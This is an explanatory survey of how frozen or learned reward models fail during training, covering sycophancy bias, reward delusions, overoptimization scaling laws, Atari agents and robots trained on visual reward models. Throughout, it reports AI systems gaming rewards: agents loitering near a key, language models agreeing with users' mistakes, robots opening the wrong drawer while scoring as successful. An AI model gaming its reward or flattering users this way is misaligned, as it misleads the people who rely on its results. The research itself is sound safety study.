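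Training also favours behaviours that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 100 behaviours are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The behaviour with the highest score will be overrated by about 0.25 on average, or by about 0.32 if there are 1,000 behaviours. Choosing it does no harm if the behaviours are equally good, although its predicted reward will exceed its true reward. But if the behaviours differ in quality and the differences are small compared with the errors, the agent may choose a worse behaviour because the model overrates it.

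A constant offset has no effect when each episode is a single decision. Adding the same amount to every reward multiplies every weight in the reweighting formula by the same number, and dividing by Z cancels that number. The offset also cancels in policy gradient, which compares each score with the average. For a language model, the offset can differ between prompts without changing the policy, because each reply is compared only with other replies to the same prompt. In the treasure maze, where an episode has many steps, a positive offset can reward the agent for wandering, and a positive offset in only one part of the maze would draw the agent there.

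Collecting more data does not correct a bias that labellers share. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If labellers tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, a reward model that fits their preferences perfectly will also reward agreement. More labels, or more labellers with the same tendency, only make the estimate of the biased preference more precise.

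The average reward depends on how strongly people prefer one reply to another, as well as on how many comparisons each reply tends to win. Suppose that an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth only 1% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate means a reward difference of about 0.4 in favour of agreement, and a 1% win rate means a difference of about 4.6 against it. The nine differences in favour of agreement add up to about 3.6, which is less than 4.6, so the average reward slightly favours correction even though the agreeing reply wins most comparisons with nine of the ten corrections.

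Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards agreeing with the user. For each question in which a user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged the language model's reply, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model can therefore improve behaviour on some questions and worsen it on others, which an average over all questions could hide.

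The starting policy also affects how much a bias can grow. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows that behaviour. At 50% this factor is 0.25, and at 1% it is about 0.01. A bias towards a behaviour the policy almost never shows therefore has little effect at first, unless the reward for it is very high.

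A reward model can give unseen states spuriously high scores, sometimes higher than those of states that earn true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call these errors reward delusions. Their test environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns true reward for staying in the inner one. The agents that supplied the training clips mostly stayed there, so the reward model learned little about the outer room and sometimes scored parts of it higher than anything inside. The original agents' good behaviour hid this fault until the researchers froze the reward models and computed new policies for them. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly no true reward.

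### Errors that stay harmless, and errors that help

Shang and colleagues prove that if the learned and true rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable outcomes, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. Their proof covers a simplified policy that makes one decision per episode. The guarantee weakens quickly because the maximum probability it allows for the wrongly scored outcomes shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

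The drawer example shows why an unlikely error can matter later. If the starting policy also performs a trick once in a million attempts, and the reward model gives that trick a score of 1.00, the robot uses it in about 0.07% of attempts at a β of 0.05 and about 64% at a β of 0.02. Tests of the starting policy would almost certainly miss the trick, and so would tests after moderate training.

Some errors even help the policy improve. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best outcome had a true reward of 1, a mediocre outcome 0.8, and everything else −1. The mediocre outcome was more likely at the start, so a policy trained on the true reward concentrated on it and then improved very slowly. The policy went straight to the best outcome when the mediocre one was wrongly given a reward of −1.

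A similar effect occurred when a language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for following either one could lead it to learn only the easy one. The volunteers' early praise for exploring the maze could trap an agent in the same way, because exploring is common at first and better than getting stuck. A correct reward for partial progress can therefore slow an agent's learning, depending on how often the agent already succeeds.

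### What a low error can and cannot guarantee

The effect of an error depends on the policy, so a small average error is only weak protection against a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to high regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy trained on the learned reward. Luo and colleagues cite this result as one reason to test how a reward model behaves when a policy is trained on it, as well as how well it predicts.

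A reward model can have a small average error on recorded data but a large one on the behaviour of a policy trained with it. Suppose that the model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 recorded steps but gives 1 instead of −1 on the remaining step. Its average error is only 0.002. If the agent can repeat that step and nothing else scores above 0.9, the policy that maximises the learned reward repeats it all the time. The model's average error on that policy's behaviour is then 2, a thousand times larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the same mechanism, in which training can concentrate on the places where the reward model's errors are large and positive.

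A reward model with low error can train a good policy but doesn't guarantee one, and its accuracy predicts the result less well than one might expect. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy at ranking replies and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of the accuracy measure that ignored errors unlikely to do harm.

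A guarantee becomes possible if it also takes into account how far the policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues prove one that uses r, the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the starting policy's behaviour:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured against the starting policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The χ² term compares how often the new and starting policies take each action in each state. It is the average of (new frequency / starting frequency) over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

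Suppose that r is 0.9 and the new policy spends 2% of its steps on a behavior that used to take up 1%. The square root is then about 0.04, so the true reward is guaranteed to rise if the learned reward rises by more than 0.04 standard deviations. If the new policy spends 50% of its steps on that behavior, χ² is about 24 and the square root is about 2.1, so the learned reward must rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The true reward may still improve after a smaller rise, but this isn't guaranteed.

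The theorem requires r to be positive and the new policy to do only things that the starting policy sometimes did. It therefore doesn't apply when the reward model gives a spuriously high score in a room that the starting policy never enters. Using the theorem also requires an estimate of r, which takes at least some measurements of the true reward.

### Why more old data may not be enough

More feedback on the old behaviour would reduce random errors, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that even an unlimited amount may not be enough, because a reward network usually can't reproduce human judgement exactly. Training finds the closest fit for the behaviour in the training data. When the policy changes, a different fit is usually best for its new behaviour, but the frozen model keeps the old one.

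A linear reward model can become wrong as the agent's behavior changes. Suppose the true reward for walking at speed x is 2x − x², which is highest at a speed of 1. During the guidance phase, the agent walks at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The best linear fit to the rewards in that range has a slope of 1.5, so training makes the agent walk faster. Once the agent walks at speeds between 1 and 1.5, the best fit has a slope of −0.5, and the agent should slow down. But the frozen model still has a slope of 1.5, so training keeps making the agent faster. More ratings of slow walking would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the 1.5 slope more precise.

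An estimate is inconsistent if it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues show that the reward model's parameters are generally inconsistent for every policy after the first update. This generally makes the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, inconsistent too. The process may therefore fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. To address this, they reweight the old labels to match the current policy.

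The argument depends on the reward model being too simple for the task. A model that could represent parabolas would learn the whole curve from slow walking alone, and the agent would stop speeding up when its speed reached 1. The argument also doesn't determine how large the error will be. If the model's best fits to the old and new behaviour are nearly the same, training on the frozen model may still improve the policy for a long time.

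GUIDE's reward model learned from ten minutes of human feedback given while the agent was improving. This is an advantage because its data cover a range of policies. But once the model is frozen, it remains a compromise between the policies from those ten minutes, even if the agent behaves differently an hour later.

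## Games, simulated control and language models: experiments with frozen reward models

Researchers have trained policies on frozen reward models in Atari games, simulated control and language tasks to see what happens over long runs. In nearly all of these experiments, a program or a larger model replaced the human evaluator. This let the researchers measure the true reward throughout, but the feedback lacked most kinds of human inconsistency.

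### New Atari agents on frozen rewards

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test. The agents began by imitating an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play, so the labelled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

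Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run in each of nine games and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents seemed to have an advantage because their reward models were fully trained from the start, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

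When trained on labels from the program, these reward models gave totals that generally matched the true totals well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. Ibarz and colleagues think agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. Suppose picking up a key is worth 100 points, but the reward model gives 10 points for every step spent near the key, and a normal approach takes ten such steps. Any clip that shows the whole approach gets the right total, so comparing such clips won't reveal the error. But an agent that stands beside the key without taking it earns 10 points per step for as long as it stays there.

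While feedback continued, the game score also sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but it then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, which fits what Christiano and colleagues had seen when they collected all their labels at the start.

Continuing feedback can't correct an evaluator who rewards the wrong thing, though. In Pong and Breakout, a human labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball could then increase the agent's reward, because the restart offered an easy hit.

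The frozen-model test was a small part of the study, and the published training curves show one run for each of three games. The three games with large failures are all hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also so rare that many pairs of clips are tied and add little to the reward model's training. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model trained alongside a successful agent can fail when used to train a new agent, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

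### A better agent and a worse reward model

In 2023, McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures, using a simulated running figure called HalfCheetah. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 rounds, but the researchers varied how much the original agent trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

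More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. Choosing a reward model by the score of the agent trained alongside it would therefore have worked badly for any new agent.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels had come to cover too narrow a range of behaviour. An agent that trains longer between rounds becomes competent in fewer rounds, so fewer of its clips show bad running. Suppose it needs 400,000 steps to become competent. With a total of 1 million steps, each round lasts 20,000, so 20 of the 50 rounds, or 800 comparisons, come from before the agent is competent. With 8 million steps, each round lasts 160,000, and only two or three rounds, or about 100 comparisons, come from that stage. The reward model then learns a lot about the differences between good runs but little about getting from flailing to running, which a new agent has to do first. The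 original agent probably avoided this problem because it went through that stage with an earlier version of the reward model, fitted to its clumsy behaviour at the time.

The recorded clips support this account. In an example with 8 million steps, they cluster at high true rewards, while in one with 1 million they cover the range more evenly. But McKinney and colleagues didn't test the idea directly, for instance by replacing some of the good clips with clumsy ones and keeping everything else the same. The effect also didn't appear in a small grid world, where new agents did slightly better than the originals. The learned reward there moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy, but the new agents behaved no worse.

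In the two-room task, where some new agents had earned almost no true reward, averaging five reward models fixed the problem. Across 20 random seeds, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had supplied its training clips. Networks trained on different samples of the labels tend to make different errors in places the labels don't cover, so averaging them leaves fewer places where the predicted reward is wrongly high and could attract an agent. The original agents performed about the same with one model as with five, so their scores would not have shown the benefit. The task had only 400 cells, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work in larger tasks.

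### Measuring the rise and fall

The Atari and HalfCheetah experiments show that training can go wrong, but they don't give a rule for when it will. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for such a rule in language models. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

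Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one, so the policy's weights never change. Reinforcement learning does change them. In both cases the researchers measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

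R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains by moving away from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that gain diminishes with distance. Each method has its own α and β. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β decreased as the reward model grew.

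The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β × ln d − β, is zero, which is at d = exp(α / β − 1). The gain there is β × d. With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, with a gain of about 1.48.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

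For best-of-n, the score peaks at a distance of d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α / (2β) as the maximum score.

Under the reinforcement-learning formula, whatever the coefficients, a policy at half the peak distance has 85% of the largest possible gain, one at 1.5 times that distance has 89%, and one at twice the distance has 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty for moving away, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold, a run that peaks at step 1,000 has lost all its gain by about step 2,700. Stopping slightly early or late therefore loses little. Stopping much too early can lose no more than the whole gain, but stopping much too late can leave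 the policy worse than it was at the start, and the formula sets no limit on how much worse.

Noise alone would not cause the decline. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. A reply whose learned reward is 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average, and the expected true reward keeps rising as the learned reward rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

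The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is a strong test. The reinforcement-learning formula had no comparable advance test, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. That threshold is for this language task and is little help in estimating how many comparisons a maze task would need.

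The largest limitation is that the curves only measure how far a small reward model departs from the gold model, which is a large model of the same kind. They don't measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### What later studies changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization curve in methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

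*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same rise and fall with much smaller models, a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In the first round of training, on a single fixed reward model, the true score collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative.

A similar decline occurs when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached a true score of 31.2% on a separate test at around step 240. It averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score it was trained to raise kept climbing to 72%. A policy trained on science questions declined in the same way, but it lost 22 points from its peak of 67.5%, which would matter far more to anyone using it.

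Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of feedback limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not described cleanly. Their result is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K passes roughly ln M, moving further brings no more true reward and risks losing some. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. By this formula, 500 times as much feedback supports only twice the KL divergence and about 1.4 times the gain.

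Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose among up to 8,192 replies. With error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain, though ln M did nearly as well. They tested only best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of replies, so they haven't shown that the rule holds for a policy whose weights change, or for human labels. ln M also can't be used directly as a limit on a reinforcement-learning run, because Gao and colleagues found that such runs use far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

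Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, again found that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy, this time in creative writing. Each reward model was a language model that read two stories and picked the better one. It stayed frozen while a policy trained on its choices. Some reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered immediately. The reward models that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with reward models that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

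One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained by the same kind of judge, but one that had no task-specific training, was rated 542. The researchers also saved a reasoning judge at several points in its own training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Results with larger policies were less predictable. With the same reasoning judge, a policy of 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and one of 8 billion at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both findings may hold, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Weaker penalties for moving away from a reference policy also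 gave higher peak ratings within the range tested. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted mainly like stopping early, so the stronger penalties here may have kept the policy from reaching its peak.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge is somewhat doubtful because the gold judge also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family, so it may favour policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the policies trained by immediate-answer judges 42 times, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its peak opened with the same line, which few readers would call good creative writing, whatever the gold judge's rating.

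The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished outputs. In that analysis, the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline at once, or decline and then improve, depending on conditions. Ibarz and colleagues likewise reported a much worse result in only three of their nine games. Gao's formula is therefore a reasonable warning about long runs, but its shape and coefficients may not hold for a new task.

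### Continuing the same policy

Unlike the new agents in Atari and HalfCheetah, an agent that keeps training after live feedback stops doesn't start from nearly random behaviour. The narrow labels that hurt new agents in HalfCheetah might even suit it, because they cover the kind of behaviour it already shows. So a reward model that is too poor to train a new agent can still be good enough to improve the existing one.

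The language-model experiments are closer to continuation in this respect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, and in the first round of Wolf and colleagues', the reward model learned from replies written by the starting policy, so policy training began with replies similar to those in the reward model's training data. The policy improved for a while, then moved away from those replies and got worse. Starting near the data can therefore delay the damage without preventing it. Unlike a game agent that stands beside a key, a language model can't collect the same mistaken reward at every step, because each reply gets a single score and then ends.

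There is little direct evidence on game agents that keep training after human feedback stops. Bewley and Lecue's two agents got worse after their feedback ended, while Ji and Chen's best agents stayed ahead for 50 minutes. But 50 minutes is a short run, and a good result from a short run gives little assurance about a much longer one. For example, an agent that stumbles on a loophole once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 2% chance of finding it within 200 episodes but will almost certainly find it within 100,000.

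Wolf and colleagues trained policies over four rounds. In each round, the gold model labelled new replies and the researchers trained a new reward model. Some policies continued from the end of the previous round, while others restarted from the original supervised policy, a language model trained only to imitate example replies. Restarting was the most reliable choice. The continued policies had overoptimized early and did not recover. Their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although restarted policies improved with feedback collected in the same way. Long training had also made the continued policies' replies less varied, which left those policies less to learn from.

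The policies that carried on had already been damaged by training on a reward model, whereas a guided agent comes from live feedback, so this is not an exact comparison. It still shows that fresh feedback may come too late to fix a policy that has gone wrong, which is another reason to keep the checkpoint saved at the switch.

A decisive experiment would train two agents on the same frozen reward model for the same number of steps, one from the checkpoint trained with human feedback and one from scratch, and measure the true reward throughout. Neither Ibarz and colleagues nor McKinney and colleagues did this. They compared new agents with originals that had trained while the reward model was still changing, so the agents differed both in their starting point and in whether the reward model was corrected during training. If the continued agent kept improving while the new one failed, the reward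 model would be usable near the behaviour learned with human feedback and unsafe elsewhere. If both eventually declined, a good starting point would only have delayed the decline.

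## Robots trained on visual reward models

A simulator can report how far a drawer is open, but a real robot usually has no such score. Either someone judges every attempt, or engineers write a reward by hand and adjust it by trial and error. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the lack of accurate rewards has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots. A visual reward model scores the robot's attempts from camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", so the robot can practise without a person judging each one.

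Many visual reward models learn from recorded demonstrations or from people's scores of other robots' attempts, rather than from one evaluator's live ratings. Once frozen, they do the same job as a reward model used after human feedback stops.

### One person for several robots

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started with a network that had already learned about images and text from the web. They trained it on robot demonstrations to copy the demonstrator's next action and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. They then froze one copy as the reward model and let another continue training as the policy. The reward for each step is

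reward = predicted steps left before it − predicted steps left after it

If the predicted number of steps falls from 20 to 18, the robot receives a reward of 2. If the robot drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 5 to 40, the reward is −35. The attempt counts as a success when the predicted number of steps is very small. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training the network to predict separately whether the task was done.

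This reward also avoids the positive circuits that made Knox and Stone's agents fail. Without discounting, a loop that returns the robot to the same predicted number of steps left earns zero total reward. With the γ of 0.9 used here, the reward acts like a per-step penalty of 0.1 times that number, so delay lowers the robot's return. The penalty is smallest where the demonstrators could finish quickly, and Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this keeps the robot near situations that the demonstrations handle well.

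In the main test on real robots, arms followed instructions to push coloured blocks towards each other. One person looked after three or four robots, putting back blocks that fell off the table and reshuffling the blocks on any table that had gone about five minutes without a reset, but did not score the attempts. After about 20 hours, the success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. The robots made only about 3% as many practice attempts as there were demonstrations of this task in the full dataset.

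Practice also improved success more than extra demonstrations did. In simulation, adding 10% more robot time as practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

The robots could also practise with an object that the demonstrations never showed. When the researchers replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, two robots improved from about 63% to 85% in eight hours. A badly placed push makes a banana spin on the spot, so the robots learned to push it at the middle or the tips. These results depended on the reward model's earlier training on web data, since a model with the same architecture but no earlier training gave little useful guidance when demonstrations were few.

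In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the learned reward was incomplete because the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus from the simulator when it had. They also report that training after the success rate peaked could lower it. In the simulated block task, they stopped training when success seemed to level off, which requires measuring true success during training.

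### Wrong scores on real attempts

Lee and colleagues tested how well 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text, could score 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model received a recording of an attempt and the instruction, then scored the outcome from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. People had checked that the reference scores were justified.

The researchers' own RoboReward 8B was the most accurate model, with an average error of 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, had an average error of 0.91, and the weakest model 1.61. Errors also varied widely between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another, so a low average is weak evidence that a model will be accurate with a new robot, camera or task.

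Reward models misjudge failures partly because most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues turned videos of successes into failures by cutting them short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. When they trained a smaller version of their model without these examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, even though the training data still included real failures from one type of robot.

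They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward models had not seen. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging every attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between 50% and 75% is only five attempts, but the more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks. In simulation, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83, much higher than the correlations below 0.4 that Shang and colleagues found for language models. Lee and colleagues compared one model at several stages of training, including before it had learned the task, so some of their reward models were probably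 very poor. Accuracy may be more useful for ruling out a bad reward model than for choosing between two good ones.

### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

A robot can fail to learn a task because it exploits errors in its reward model or because the rewards are too uninformative. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes by comparing perceived success, based on the highest progress the reward model predicts during an attempt, with true success, based on the highest true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward model correctly scored the attempt as a failure, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

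Suppose two robots both have a true success rate of 5%, but one has a perceived success rate of 90% and the other 10%. Measuring only true success would miss this difference. More training would probably reinforce the behavior that makes the first robot appear to succeed, whereas the second might still learn from a more detailed reward.

Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real tabletop. The robots began with random actions and received no reward except a reward model's predictions. With GPT-5 as the reward model, robots reached at least 50% success on seven tasks, and with Gemini on five. Most failures with these two models involved reward hacking. With SOLE-R1, the researchers' own reward model, robots reached that level on 24 tasks, and failures more often came from weak rewards.

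SOLE-R1 describes what has changed since the last step, then predicts progress on a scale from −100 to 100. Without this reasoning, its predictions became flatter and noisier, and more failures came from weak rewards. When it learned only from expert demonstrations, reward hacking increased instead, because the model gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. The full training data therefore included simulated attempts with random actions inserted and real videos with parts played backwards.

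All the models sometimes missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects or treated being near an object as progress. The effect of such a mistake depends on how the reward is calculated. Schroeder and colleagues clip and scale the predicted progress and use it as the reward at every step. A robot hovering beside a mug could therefore keep collecting reward for a mistaken prediction, like the Atari agent standing beside the key. Rewarding changes in progress, as in the block-pushing experiments, would count the mistake only once. The researchers tried this but found that the simpler reward was enough.

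### Opening the wrong drawer

Comparing perceived and true success reveals a robot that scores well but keeps failing. The comparison can miss a robot that gets better at its task while also learning to do something else wrong. Luo and colleagues designed CRITICHACK to look for this second problem.

In the researchers' first task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the researchers counted it as a wrong-drawer failure. They measured these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models did not receive.

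The main reward model, Robometer, received eight images from an attempt and the instruction, and returned a probability of success. It stayed frozen while a policy that had learned from demonstrations trained for 5,040 attempts. In a control experiment, the same policy trained with the true reward, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers trained five policies with Robometer, five with the true reward, and three with RoboReward 8B, and tested each on the same 512 starting conditions.

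| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. Both figures rose in every Robometer run. Since the control used the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training, the extra failures must have come from the reward. The failure count leaves out successful attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With those included, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and by 5.0 points under the true reward.

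In a second set of Robometer runs, with another starting policy and cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had previously failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training therefore mainly replaced other failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures, both of which Robometer scored highly.

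Robometer's own published training method has the same weakness. It ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In recorded drawer attempts, the prediction passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Three policies trained on this method's reward also had more wrong-drawer failures, by 11.1 points.

The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

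| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, the policies trained with Robometer had a wrong-drawer failure rate 14.2 points higher than those trained with the true reward (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Their success rate was 6.7 points higher than the starting policy's, but this gain was less certain (95% interval −2.5 to 15.9).

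### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

Before training, Robometer appeared to distinguish the drawer policy's successes from its failures accurately. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

But the policy had two very different kinds of failure. Of its 424 failures in 512 attempts, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or about 17%, and the other 352 were plain failures. Robometer's AUROC for successes against plain failures was 0.914, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

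0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In the second set of experiments, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not. Across policies from before, during and after training, its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

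The mix of failures also changes as the policy learns. After Robometer training, wrong-drawer failures made up about a third of all failures. If the two AUROCs had stayed at 0.539 and 0.914, this change alone would have lowered the overall figure to about 0.78. An accuracy measured on the starting policy can therefore become outdated even if the reward model ranks every kind of attempt as well as before.

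To find the cause of Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction while keeping the images the same. With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the scores clearly depended on part of the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer.

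### Predicting the failure before training

This problem was predictable from the starting policy's attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, nearly the same as the 0.64 for successes and well above the 0.32 average over all attempts. Under the reweighting formula described earlier, scoring that far above average was enough to make wrong-drawer failures more common, because they could replace the many plain failures that scored low.

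Stronger training can also make successes less frequent. Luo and colleagues tested a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which made the robot move differently. In one run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

A second task tested predictions made in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacking from one position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, stacking the correct cube scored 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second, and stacking the decoy scored 0.52 and 0.67.

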